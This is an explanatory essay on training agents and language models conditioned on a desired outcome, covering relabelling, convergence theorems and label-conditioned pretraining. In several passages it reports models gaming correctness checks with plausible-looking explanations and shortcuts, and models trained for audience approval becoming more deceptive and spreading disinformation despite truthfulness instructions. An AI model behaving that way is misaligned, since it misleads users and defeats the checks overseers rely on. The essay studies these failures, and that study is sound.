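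Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue for a different cause. They taught models invented facts about places. Accuracy on facts the model had known before fell by up to 39 percentage points when the places had realistic names, but by at most 4 when the names were random codes, even with a million new facts. If the models had simply learned to answer whether or not they knew, the kind of name shouldn't have mattered. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with similar old ones. Both explanations could be right, because Kaplan and colleagues measured how often models forgot what they had known, whereas the biographies also tested what models do when they never knew the answer.

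The evidence for the second claim is indirect. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) tested whether models process their own text differently from text by other models. A base model, trained only to predict text, showed almost no difference, as expected under the delusion account. Models further trained as assistants made more confident predictions when continuing their own text. These models can apparently distinguish their own words from other text, as they would need to do to avoid delusion. But greater confidence could mean either that a model is following a plan or that it is more deluded, and the experiments did not measure confidence in facts.

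*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that a single sentence in a model's reasoning can strongly affect its next action. The researchers interrupted models working on a grid task and added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct. Even when the model had given its original choice a probability of at least 95%, it switched to the other move in 62.5% of cases. When that probability was below 70%, it always switched. The added sentence contained no new information about the grid. Because the researchers wrote it, the experiment doesn't show that a model's own guesses have the same effect.

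The claim that language models become more confident in their guesses by writing them therefore remains a conjecture. A direct test would have a model guess a fact it hasn't learned, then measure whether writing the guess raises the probability the model assigns to its being true.

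## The agent's own later choices, and retraining on them

An agent can be wrong about what it will do next even when the record leaves nothing out. P(z | s, a) reflects what the people in the data usually did after action a, but the conditioned agent will again choose an action that suits the target at the next step. Douglas and colleagues describe this as predictor-policy incoherence. It differs from delusion, in which the agent is wrong about facts that already hold.

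### Three cards

Their example is a game of three rounds. In each round the player lays down a diamond or a heart:

- Three diamonds always win.
- A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever cards follow.
- A diamond in the first round loses if any heart follows.

The best plan is to play three diamonds, but players who choose at random rarely complete it. Of all their games, they win 1/8 with three diamonds and another 1/4 after opening with a heart, for a total of 0.375, so only 0.125/0.375 = 1/3 of their wins begin with a diamond.

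A policy conditioned on winning therefore opens with a diamond a third of the time. When it does, it always plays two more diamonds, since no other cards ever won after that opening. Its real chance of winning after a diamond is 1, but the conditioning formula uses the random players' chance of 1/4.

The heart is a spurious strategy in the sense defined earlier. It is evidence of winning in the data (0.5 against 0.375), but the conditioned agent would do better to draw its first card at random, which would win 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its games.

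A few good players in the data make little difference. If one player in a hundred always plays three diamonds and the rest play at random, the conditioned policy opens with a diamond 35% of the time.

Conditioning still raises the win rate from 0.375 to 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.667, consistent with the guarantee for a single update. The harm also depends on the coin toss after a heart. If a heart earned half a point for certain and three diamonds earned a full point, a policy conditioned on a full point would always open with a diamond.

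### Good openings that nobody follows up

Despite what that suggests, an agent's later choices can still do harm in a deterministic environment, though in a different way. The example in which Brandfonbrener and colleagues need exponentially many episodes shows this.

Each episode has H steps and starts with a choice between two openings. Every right action earns 1 point after the rich opening and half a point after the poor one. A player who takes a wrong action earns nothing more in that episode. The recorded players choose the right action only 10% of the time after the rich opening, but 50% of the time after the poor one.

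To finish with k points, a player needs k right actions after the rich opening and 2k after the poor one. The chances of doing so fall in proportion to 0.1^k and 0.5^(2k) = 0.25^k, respectively. Each extra point in the target multiplies the odds of the rich opening by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4, so raising the target from 1 to 6 cuts those odds by a factor of nearly 100. A higher target thus makes the agent more likely to choose the poor opening, which can earn less. This changes only when the target exceeds H/2, the most that the poor opening can earn, and almost no recorded episode earns that much.

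The misjudgement is the same as in the card game. An agent with a reachable target would choose the right action as often as it needed to after either opening, but the formula uses the players' habits. The harm is different, because it comes from having to settle for a target that the data contain. When the agent is asked for 3 points, it gets exactly 3 with either opening, so the poor opening is not a spurious strategy for that target.

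A value-based method avoids this by using dynamic programming, which works backwards. It needs only data showing that a right action after the rich opening earns a point and leaves the player free to earn another. If the players choose the two openings equally often, one episode in twenty contains such an action.

The failure to stitch parts of different episodes is an extreme case of the same problem. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe two groups of episodes that meet at a crossroads. Half the episodes that start at A reach the crossroads, and all of those take the wrong turn. The episodes that start at B always take the correct turn. An agent that starts at A should go to the crossroads and take the correct turn, but no recorded episode from A succeeded, so the formula is undefined for a target of success. With a target of failure, the agent goes to the crossroads half the time and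 then takes the wrong turn.

The researchers tested a version of this with a point that moves around a wall. The simple RvS network did almost as well as the value-based methods at first, while the decision transformer failed completely. The transformer takes the history as input, so it reproduced what earlier agents with that history had done. When the researchers added episodes that led away from the goal, RvS failed too. They concluded that it had succeeded earlier by copying the usual first part of the route, not by using the target.

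### Playing again with the new policy

The natural remedy is to let the conditioned agent act, record what happens and train on that, so that the new data reflect the agent's own later choices. The padlock experiment used this remedy against delusion, and RECAP's cycle of practice and relabelling updates its estimates in the same way.

In the crossroads example, one round of retraining could be enough. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the agent starts by imitating what people did at each place, without conditioning on a target. It reaches the crossroads half the time and takes the correct turn on two-thirds of those visits, so a third of its attempts succeed. Its own record then contains the missing combination. Because the environment is deterministic, a policy trained on that record and conditioned on success always succeeds.

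The card game takes longer. In each round, the agent plays with its current policy, and the next policy imitates the winning games:

| Policy | Opens with a diamond | Wins after a diamond | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| After round 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.667 |
| After round 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| After round 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.833 |
| After round 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 0.9 |

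Each round multiplies the odds of opening with a diamond by the win rate after a diamond divided by the win rate after a heart. In round 1, this factor is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. From round 2 onwards, the agent always follows a diamond with two more diamonds, so the factor is 1/(1/2) = 2. The first update corrects the later cards but makes the opening worse, and the second only returns the opening to its original odds. The diamond's share of openings passes 99% in round 9.

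The setback grows quickly with the length of the game. If winning took twenty diamonds instead of three, the first update would cut the odds of a diamond opening to 1 in 262,144, and it would take 18 more rounds to get back to even odds. That calculation assumes exact probabilities. With real data, the agent would probably not see any winning games that began with a diamond, and it would permanently stop opening with one.

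### What the convergence theorems promise

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated rounds lead to an optimal policy under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and steps, and every episode starts in the same state.
- Each episode ends in success or failure.
- The original policy gives every action in every state a nonzero probability.
- Each update uses the exact probabilities, as if from unlimited data.

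The proof works backwards from the last step. The final choices improve regardless of which actions came before them. Once they have settled, each round of retraining makes the best earlier action more likely relative to the others.

The proof also states that equally good actions keep their original proportions, which is not generally true. If a heart opening always won in the card game, the first update would cut the share of diamond openings from 1/2 to 1/5. Later updates would leave it at 1/5, although both openings would then always win. This doesn't affect the win rate.

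Brun and Sun (October 2026) proved a more general result for their version of the update, which uses average returns instead of success rates. The average return converges to the highest that any policy could achieve using only actions the original policy sometimes took. The theorem assumes non-negative rewards and a positive average return from every state that matters.

This update also handles the rich and poor openings. With 20-step episodes, the recorded players average 0.11 points after the rich opening and 0.5 after the poor one. If they choose the openings equally often, the first update cuts the rich opening's share to 18% and eliminates later wrong actions, because those earn nothing. From then on the rich opening earns twice as much as the poor one, and its share rises to 31%, 47% and 64% over the next three rounds. After four rounds, the agent prefers the rich opening, without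 needing a one-in-ten-billion episode.

For tasks with a single choice, Brun and Sun give a simple rate. Let D be the probability that the original policy takes a best action, and let E be the best average reward divided by the second-best. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy is within ε of the best possible after k rounds if

k ≥ min{ log((1 − D)/(Dε)) / log E, log(1/D)/ε }

If the original policy takes the best action once in 10,000 times, and that action earns twice as much as any other, twenty rounds are enough to get within 0.01 of the best average. The method is much slower when the actions are nearly equal. In Russo's example with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 after 346 rounds, though the exact calculation shows that 110 rounds are enough.

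The guarantee for longer tasks is far weaker. Brun and Sun discount rewards by a factor γ per step, so later rewards count for less. Getting within ε of the best return takes at most on the order of (1/ε)^p rounds, where p depends on the task. If γ is 0.9 and the best action in every state is worth at least half the maximum under the original policy, their general formula gives a p of about 98. For ε = 0.1, the bound is then around 10^98 rounds. They stress that this is an upper bound and that typical tasks may need fewer rounds, as the card game does.

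A related theorem from 2022 guarantees that the gap eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, but it doesn't specify when this begins. Standard value-based methods shrink the gap at that kind of rate from the start. Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slowness, because small changes make learning more stable. The update also never fully eliminates an action with a positive average return, so the agent can still discover in later rounds that the action is better than it first seemed.

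### Tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small decision transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning and recorded 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random. They then trained the model on those games and repeated the process once more. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0:

| Model, conditioned on winning | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
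|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The scores improved, mostly in the first round, but were still well short of good play. A perfect player never loses, and two random players would score about 0.65 and 0.35 against each other.

Measured incoherence fell and then rose again, and for the player moving first it ended higher than it began. This is consistent with the theorem, under which incoherence only has to approach zero eventually. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the conditioned policy from the unconditioned one, summed over states in the formal definition. For the opening of the card game alone, it rises slightly and then falls (0.057, 0.059, 0.057, 0.044).

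The measure also may not reliably indicate the error it is named after, because it shows how far conditioning would move the policy for any reason. In the two-road example, a target of 20 minutes gives a divergence of 0.13, even though the drivers make only one choice and so have no later choices to misjudge.

The higher scores also don't prove that the model improved because it knew more about its own later choices. A list of all possible games differs from a sample of games against a random opponent, so the new games also taught the model how its opponent behaved. The model always moved first in those games, yet its score when moving second rose too. Training on an equal number of games between random players would have helped separate the two explanations.

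Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers could exploit this error to limit what a powerful model does, by choosing training data that leaves the model mistaken about which complex plans it could carry out. Their own theorem implies that further training on the model's outputs would tend to correct that mistake.

### One order or many

Other results seem to contradict this optimism. In 2022, Miroslav Štrupl and colleagues showed that upside-down reinforcement learning can diverge in random environments. Its rounds need not improve the policy or lead to an optimal one. A later analysis by Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) shows what separates the two cases.

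The convergence theorems concern an agent that always pursues the same success criterion and learns from the episodes that meet it. An agent trained by upside-down reinforcement learning receives many different commands. It learns from every episode, labelled with the result it actually produced, whatever the command was. If z′ is the command given and z the result achieved, the new policy for command z satisfies

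π_new(a | s, z) ∝ Σ P(z′ | s) · π_old(a | s, z′) · P(z | s, a, z′)

where the sum is over all commands z′. The last factor is how often z follows when the agent takes action a and then continues to pursue z′.

If the engineer keeps only the episodes that achieved the command they were given, the sum has only the term z′ = z. The update then multiplies the old policy for z by its own success rates. This is reward-weighted regression, and Štrupl and colleagues note that it always converges to an optimal policy.

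The card game shows what the other terms do. Suppose the agent receives an order to win in half of its games and an order to lose in the rest. Every game goes into the training data with its actual result as the label. The table shows how often the agent wins when its order is to win:

| Policy | All orders are to win | Half of the orders are to lose |
|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
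| After round 2 | 0.75 | 0.692 |
| After round 3 | 0.833 | 0.707 |
| After round 4 | 0.9 | 0.716 |
| In the limit | 1 | 0.726 |

When the agent can be ordered either to win or to lose, learning stalls. An agent ordered to lose often opens with a diamond and then loses on purpose by playing a heart. Those games count as evidence against opening with a diamond when the order is to win. Eventually the agent opens with a diamond about 45% of the time under both orders. Diamond and heart openings then each win half of their games. Since the opening is no longer evidence of the result, training stops changing how often the agent chooses each one.

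The incoherence never disappears here because the agent's own data still mix later choices made for different purposes. Relabelling alone does not cause it. If every order is the same and the engineer labels only whole remaining episodes, the sum again has one term. In the full version of upside-down reinforcement learning, the engineer also cuts episodes into shorter pieces, which adds commands with different deadlines.

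The choice of commands can decide whether training converges. Srivastava and colleagues' original version takes its commands from the best recent episodes. Štrupl and colleagues point out that this helps if the return is either 0 or 1 and the agent trains on segments that run to the end of the episode. Successful episodes gradually fill the pool that supplies the commands, every command becomes 1, and the method turns into reward-weighted regression. Taking commands from the best episodes does harm if high returns are rare even with the best actions and attempts to get them often end badly, because the agent then learns to pass up actions that give moderate returns but a better average.

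### Goals that compete

The averaging over goals that Eysenbach and colleagues describe is the same failure, and it lowers success even when the agent has no later choices to make. The robot at the fork, where the left path usually leads to the kitchen and the right path to the garage, dropped from 80% success to 68% with equal numbers of kitchen and garage commands. Further rounds of retraining did not change its success rate.

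Uneven commands are worse. Suppose nine commands in ten are for the kitchen:

| Policy | Reaches the kitchen when told to | Reaches the garage when told to |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| After round 1 | 78% | 38% |
| After round 2 | 79% | 31% |
| After round 3 | 80% | 27% |
| After round 4 | 80% | 24% |
| In the limit | 80% | 20% |

At the start, 90% of all trips take the left path. A fifth of those, or 18% of all trips, end in the garage by accident. Only 8% of all trips reach the garage deliberately. Most recorded arrivals at the garage are therefore accidents on the way to the kitchen, so the robot learns to go left when told to go to the garage. In the next round, it collects even fewer examples of the right-hand path.

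Eysenbach and colleagues found the same pattern in their own tests. With three goals and three actions, repeated rounds produced the best policy for one goal but left the policies for the other two worse than at the start. In a small navigation task where one goal was nine times as common as the other, the agent learned to reach the common goal efficiently but not the rare one.

Averaging across goals is most dangerous when the goals call for different actions in the same states, which is more likely with varied starting points, varied goals and a random environment. If the agent visits different states for each goal, there is nothing to average, and if the goals call for similar actions, pooling their episodes reduces noise.

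An operator who cares about only one goal can fix this by giving only that command when collecting new data. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues' correction uses the ratio of predictions made with the goal to predictions made without it. After round 1, the policy told to go to the garage takes the right path on 31% of trips, against 10% in the pooled data, a ratio of 3.08. It takes the left path on 69% of trips, against 90%, a ratio of 0.77. By this measure, the right path is four times as useful as the left for reaching the garage, which is correct. Applying these ratios to the robot's old policy for the garage keeps it on the right path.

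The ratio removes the influence of other goals on the agent's starting habits, but not on its later choices. It still measures how useful an action is when the average policy makes the remaining choices. In the card game with two orders, this makes the corrected method worse than the uncorrected one. The win rate falls from 0.667 to 0.632, 0.585 and 0.536, and approaches 0.5 as the agent gives up on diamonds altogether.

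Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that the ratio was not enough for a proof. Their full method also discards a relabelled episode unless the policies for the original and new goals would have produced it with nearly the same probability. If those probabilities differ by at most a fraction ε, the policy's return is within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. When γ is 0.9, an ε of 1% gives a bound of 1.8, which guarantees nothing, and an ε of 0.1% gives 0.18.

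They left this filter out of their main experiments because they found it unnecessary in practice. In a separate test on one navigation task, the filter did not reduce performance.

However, Štrupl and colleagues note that training only on episodes in which the agent fulfilled its command leaves far fewer examples, so the agent learns more slowly. Eysenbach and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a task where an agent had to move far to the left or far to the right. Counting only the outermost positions as successes produced worse policies when data were scarce and better ones when data were plentiful.

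### Environments with a little randomness

The conflict between commands disappears in a deterministic environment, because the policy then drops every action that rules out its target. Štrupl and colleagues prove that upside-down reinforcement learning is then optimal after a single round for every command the agent can fulfil from the states it visits. The proof requires the original policy to give every action some probability.

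They mainly ask what happens when the environment is almost deterministic. They prove that after any fixed number of rounds, the rate at which the agent fulfils its commands approaches the optimum as the randomness shrinks to zero. The policy itself need not converge. When several actions are equally good, a tiny amount of noise can change how often the agent takes each one, but this hardly affects its success. Near some random environments, by contrast, a tiny change in the probabilities can make the success rate jump.

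The effect of randomness depends on how rare a command is, as in Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for a single update. Suppose each path at the fork leads to the intended room 99% of the time, and one command in ten is still for the garage. The robot's success rate for the garage then falls from 99% to 91% in the first round and settles at about 90%. The drop is this large because trips to the kitchen outnumber trips to the garage by nine to one.

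Results for unlimited rounds are harder to prove. Štrupl and colleagues give explicit error bounds for two special cases, one of which requires the deterministic version of the task to have a unique optimal policy. They prove a fully general result only for a modified method that mixes some uniformly random behaviour into the policy in every round.

That modification is close to the online decision transformer, which other researchers introduced in 2022. An ordinary decision transformer corresponds to one round of upside-down reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset. The online version keeps training on its own episodes, samples its actions from a learned distribution and receives a bonus for keeping them varied. Štrupl and colleagues treat this bonus as similar to mixing in random behaviour. Their analysis assumes finitely many states and unlimited data. They expect the online version to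 have the same instability in random environments, because the bonus does not stop it from labelling episodes with returns that depended on luck.

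## Language models trained or prompted with a desired result

When a language model writes a token (a word or part of a word), the only immediate effect is to add it to the text. Russo therefore treats text generation as a deterministic environment in which the state is the text so far and each action is a token. Nothing like the railway gates can intervene while the model is writing.

If the model predicts every token correctly given a label z, the chain rule of probability gives

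P(x₁ | z) · P(x₂ | x₁, z) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, z) · … = P(text | z)

Writing token by token is then the same as picking a complete text at random from those that received the label. If the label depends only on the text, for example on whether it contains an email address, the generated text always matches the request.

Luck affects the result after the model has written the text, when readers vote on it, a grader scores it, customers decide whether to buy, or a market moves. In a conversation, or when the model uses tools, luck can also affect the result before the text is finished, because replies from users and programs become part of the text.

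### Three ways to ask

Developers ask language models for a result in three ways, and each approximates a different probability:

- **Labels in training.** The developer attaches a label to every training text and supplies the desired label at use. The model approximates P(text | prompt, label), as it was in the training data.
- **Fine-tuning on samples that passed a check.** The model writes many answers, a program keeps the ones that pass, and the model trains on those. The new model approximates P(text | prompt, pass), where the texts are the old model's own. This is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which Russo describes as a core part of how developers now train language models.
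- **Stating the result in a prompt.** Nobody labels anything. The model approximates P(text | prompt), where the prompt happens to contain a sentence about the result.

With the third method, the sentence's meaning comes only from the training text. On the web, "score 10/10" might come before a rave review, an advertisement or a sarcastic story about a terrible meal. If it comes before good and bad writing equally often, it doesn't make good writing more likely.

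Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, show the difference with a model trained on text from Wikipedia and Reddit. Let f be the source. An ordinary model has to guess the source from the text so far:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, f) · P(f | text)

Anyone who writes part of the text can shift P(f | text), the model's guess about f, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. Stating f in the prompt can also only shift this guess. A model trained with f as a separate input uses the label it is given instead of guessing, and predicts from P(next token | text, f) directly.

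### Early labels for tone and quality

The practice goes back at least to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for properties such as their source. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, used labels for quality instead and applied them to GPT-2, an early language model. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The model writes continuations of many prompts, and a classifier scores them.
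2. A program sorts all the texts so far into five equal groups by score and gives each group its own label.
3. The model trains on all five groups with their labels, with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. It then writes the next batch using the top label.

The researchers tested Quark on 10,000 harmless prompts, with 25 continuations each. The original model, GPT-2, wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of prompts, compared with 3.5% for Quark and 4.4% for PPO, the policy-gradient method also compared with RECAP. Quark's text stayed closer to GPT-2's in fluency than PPO's did. Human raters judged Quark's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%, but when they compared Quark with PPO, each was judged less toxic in 12% of comparisons.

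In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) moved the labels into pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from raw text. They put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code, based on an automatic score. This worked much better than labelling whole documents. The model was small, with 124 million parameters, and was trained on 3.3 billion tokens.

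When given the "good" marker, the model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for ordinary pretraining. Introducing the labels later was less effective. On a measure of leaked personal information, the model scored 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels for only the last half, and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. Deleting bad text worked better for enforcing a Python style guide, but it reduced general ability more. None of the methods was safe against an adversary, whose prompts got better at eliciting bad text over ten rounds.

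In both studies, a program computed the label from the text alone, so chance events outside the text could not affect it. The theory predicts large effects for such labels. However, the same classifiers that supplied the labels also produced the automatic scores, so the scores show control over the classifiers' output rather than over what people find offensive.

### Ratings from people

People's ratings are less dependable labels, because two people can rate the same answer differently. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) dealt with this in *SteerLM* by training a model to predict ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, humour and toxicity. They labelled all the training conversations with its predictions and trained a second model to write answers given a prompt and a set of ratings. The second model then wrote answers with the top quality rating requested, the first rated them, and the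 second was trained again on those answers and their new ratings.

GPT-4 compared the answers to 80 prompts with those of ChatGPT 3.5, whose score counts as 100%:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Same conversations, no ratings | 79.7% |
| With people's ratings | 96.2% |
| Plus extra training on the best-rated answers | 98.1% |
| With predicted ratings instead of people's | 102.7% |
| Plus two more datasets | 103.7% |
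| Plus the final round on its own answers | 104.2% |

The ratings account for most of the gain, but replacing people's ratings with predicted ones also helped. A prediction learned from many ratings is closer to what a typical rater would say than a single rating, which depends partly on who gave it. Dong and colleagues credit the improvement to this reduction in noise, which is similar to the idea behind ESPER's averages. The scores probably overstate the method's performance somewhat, since GPT-4 tended to prefer long answers and SteerLM's were about 60% longer than ChatGPT's.

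Achieved toxicity followed the requests only loosely. When the researchers asked for toxicity of 0, 3, 6 and 9, where 9 was the maximum, a separate classifier gave the answers average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 out of 1. The order is right, but even the highest setting produced mostly mild text. (The two scales need not match, so this says little about the exact size of the error.)

*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that SteerLM's training does not make the achieved ratings match the requested ones. In the paper's revised version of SteerLM, the model writes several answers to each request, then trains towards the probability each answer should have, calculated using Bayes' rule and a rating model. In another comparison, *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) found that a reimplementation of SteerLM drifted far from its starting model and became much less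 fluent.

### Tags in recent pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special marker at 5% of positions in unsafe training text and never in safe text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure avoids continuations in which the model predicts that the marker is likely. The procedure therefore relies on the model to label its own output.

Two labels can't express much, and the developer has to choose them before training begins. Castillo and colleagues replaced them with 844 features of meaning that they extracted from another language model's internal activity. They labeled each stretch of training text with some features that were present and some that were absent. They also spliced together pieces of text so that earlier words would help less in predicting later ones, which forced the model to rely on the labels. The labels enter the model through a separate channel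 that the text can't alter.

The 3-billion-parameter model responded more strongly to steering than comparable open models did to prompts or to direct changes in their internal activity. Steering also kept working when adversarial prompts called for the opposite behavior, while the other methods failed.

A label's name may be a poor guide to its effect. The researchers wanted users to be able to describe a behaviour in a sentence. They first picked the features whose written descriptions best matched the sentence, and compared these with the features that accompanied the behaviour in labelled text. The similarity was 0.03, where 1 means identical. A learned correction raised it to 0.41.

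### Labels the model has not trained on

Two experiments directly compare trained labels with untrained ones. In *RC-GRPO*, Zhong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that call software tools over several turns. One label stood for success and the other for failure, and a program decided which applied. The agents were trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task. GRPO learns nothing if all the attempts succeed or all fail, so the researchers used the labels to ask for failure in some of them.

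| Model and first stage of training | GRPO without labels | GRPO with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, expert examples only | 48.75% | 46.25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled successes and failures | 73.75% | 85.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, expert examples only | 35.00% | 35.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, labelled successes and failures | 46.25% | 48.75% |

The labels did not help when they were first introduced during GRPO. When models had already been trained on labelled examples, the labels added 11 points for Qwen. The 2.5-point gain for Llama is too small to be meaningful, because all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 tasks, so the gain would be only two tasks. The earlier training on labelled examples made more difference than the labels did during GRPO, but it also introduced failed attempts, so its effect may not be due entirely to the labels.

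Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, used written critiques as labels. A base model answered maths questions, GPT-5-nano critiqued the answers, and the base model was then trained to produce each answer given the question and the critique of that answer. The ideal result follows the familiar formula, with the critique in place of z.

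For comparison, they took a model already trained as an assistant and told it in the prompt which critique to expect. These are the results on 500 maths problems:

| Critique requested | Correct, trained on critiques | Answers with code, trained on critiques | Correct, only told in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, clear and concise | 68.5% | 22.7% | 76.2% |
| Incoherent and incomplete | 17.1% | 55.6% | 77.4% |
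| Correct but verbose | 61.1% | 46.3% | 77.5% |
| Correct and clear, with superfluous code | 53.9% | 74.3% | 76.6% |

The trained model clearly responds to the critique, while the assistant's accuracy varies by only about a point. But the trained model doesn't reliably produce what the critique describes. Three of the four critiques call for a correct answer, and accuracy under those three ranges from 54% to 69%. Asking for an incoherent answer also more than doubled the use of code, which was not requested.

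If the critic were reliable, a perfect predictor given the label "correct" would solve every question that the base model ever solved. It would have to predict from the first line which reasoning leads to the right answer. As Luo and colleagues note, the critique's probability is defined only for a complete answer, so it can't guide the writing step by step. In practice, the network learns which patterns in answers tend to accompany positive critiques.

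The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models trained to follow critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong.

### An answer with 500 upvotes

None of these labels depended much on events after the text was finished. Votes on a forum do. Suppose people write three kinds of answer, and the number of votes depends on the kind of answer, on luck and on whether it appears early, while many people are still reading the thread:

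| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Posted early | Chance of 500 votes if early | Chance of 500 votes if late | Votes otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% | 40 |
| Quick | 30% | 80% | 4% | 0.5% | 10 |
| Joke | 20% | 50% | 8% | 4% | 0 |

A developer trains a model on these answers, labeled with their votes but not their posting times, then asks it for an answer with 500 votes. The developer posts the model's answers overnight, so they always appear late.

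| Request | Careful | Quick | Joke | Average votes | Chance of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (copy the forum) | 50% | 30% | 20% | 30.0 | 1.5% |
| 500 votes | 29% | 32% | 39% | 24.7 | 2.0% |
| 500 votes, posted late | 48% | 4% | 48% | 31.6 | 2.4% |
| Always careful | 100% | 0% | 0% | 44.6 | 1.0% |

Asking the model for an answer with 500 votes nearly doubles the share of jokes, because a joke occasionally becomes very popular. It also slightly raises the share of hastily written answers. Writing quickly doesn't itself win votes, but people who write quickly also post early, and early answers get more votes. The model can reproduce the hasty style but not the early posting.

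If the developer wants a high average, both jokes and quick answers are spurious strategies. If the developer wants the best chance of 500 votes, jokes are a sensible choice, with a 4% chance, but quick answers are still spurious, with only a 0.5% chance.

Recording the posting time and requesting a late answer remove most of the quick answers, but the jokes remain. The policy then averages 31.6 votes, while copying people's late answers without a target would average 36.8. Posting time was a hidden cause that the developer could record, but a particular joke's popularity is luck.

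An average rating removes both problems. Suppose the forum shows each answer to randomly chosen readers, at times unrelated to when it was posted. The readers rate it out of 10. One reader in ten gives a careful answer a 10, and the others give it an 8. Three readers in ten give a joke a 10, and the others give it a 2. Everyone gives a quick answer a 5.

If one reader rates each answer, a model asked for a 10 writes jokes 55% of the time, because jokes are 20% of answers and have a 30% chance of a 10, while careful answers are 50% and have a 10% chance. If hundreds of readers rate each answer, careful answers average about 8.2, quick ones 5 and jokes 4.4, so a model asked for an average around 8.2 writes only careful answers.

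Averaging ratings from more readers doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share. Suppose one in ten careful-looking answers is wrong but sounds more certain, and only these wrong answers get an average rating of 9. A model asked for a 9 will write only wrong answers. The problem is that high ratings are the wrong target. The strategy for winning approval isn't spurious, since the confident tone really does raise ratings.

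*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that training models to compete for simulated audiences can make them more deceptive. Training for sales raised sales by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. Training for votes raised vote share by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

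### Right answers and lucky guesses

A reliable correctness check avoids most of these problems. The answer to a fixed question is right or wrong no matter when it appears or who reads it, so the same text always gets the same label. Success is also a yes-or-no event that the developer really wants, and Russo's guarantee for imitating successes covers that case.

STaR, a method from 2022, trains a model on its own explanations when they lead to correct answers. Its weakness is that it checks the answer but not the reasoning. Suppose a model answers multiple-choice questions with four options. On a fifth of attempts, it reasons soundly and is always right. On the rest, it guesses, writes a plausible explanation and is right a quarter of the time. Sound reasoning and lucky guesses then each produce a right answer on 20% of attempts, so half of the explanations in the new training set are bad.

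This is harmless for the questions in the training set, since the guessed option will still be right next time. On new questions, the model can reuse only the habit. It will reason soundly half the time and guess the other half, which gives it a success rate of 62.5%. That improves on 40%, but the model has also trained on many bad explanations that happened to reach the right answer.

Further rounds with new questions increase the share of correct answers that come from sound reasoning, because it succeeds four times as often as guessing. The share rises to 80% in the second round and 94% in the third. Questions with many possible answers also help. If a guess had one chance in 1,000 of being right, guesses would make up only 0.4% of the correct answers in the first round. Neither measure removes a bad method that reliably gives the right answer on the training questions, such as choosing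 the longest option when that option is always correct.

Successful answers also come disproportionately from easy questions. If the success rate is 90% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, nine out of ten successful answers will be to the easy ones. Luo and colleagues avoided this by discarding questions that the model always or never got right and keeping one right and one wrong answer to each of the others.

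In their tests, training only on correct answers raised the average over five maths benchmarks from 27.0% to 30.4%, while training on all the answers with their critiques raised it only to 28.8%. Repeated rounds of prompting the model with praise and training it on its new answers with fresh critiques then raised the average to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%.

The rounds worked only if the requested praise did not mention length. When it included words like "concise", training became unstable and the answers shrank each round, because the model fully controls their length. Maths problems often need longer answers.

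### Does a capable model simply understand the request?

One could object that a modern assistant treats "write an answer that gets 500 upvotes" as a request rather than a label. It can infer what the person wants, and it may have learned that jokes and early posting explain many high scores.

The assistant in Luo and colleagues' experiment gives this objection some support. A model that merely continued text should write a bad answer after a statement that the answer will be incoherent, but the assistant still solved 77% of the problems. Its training had apparently taught it to answer well regardless of the predicted verdict. However, it did no better when the prompt predicted praise, so the experiment is evidence that it ignored the statement rather than understood it.

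*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found that even strong models often change properties of a text that the request did not mention. For example, a model asked only to make a text easier to read might also shorten it. The paper distinguishes these side effects from changing the requested property by the wrong amount. Reinforcement learning reduced the overall error but did not eliminate the side effects. They would be expected if requests worked partly through correlations in the training text, where simple writing is often short, but plain imprecision could also produce them.

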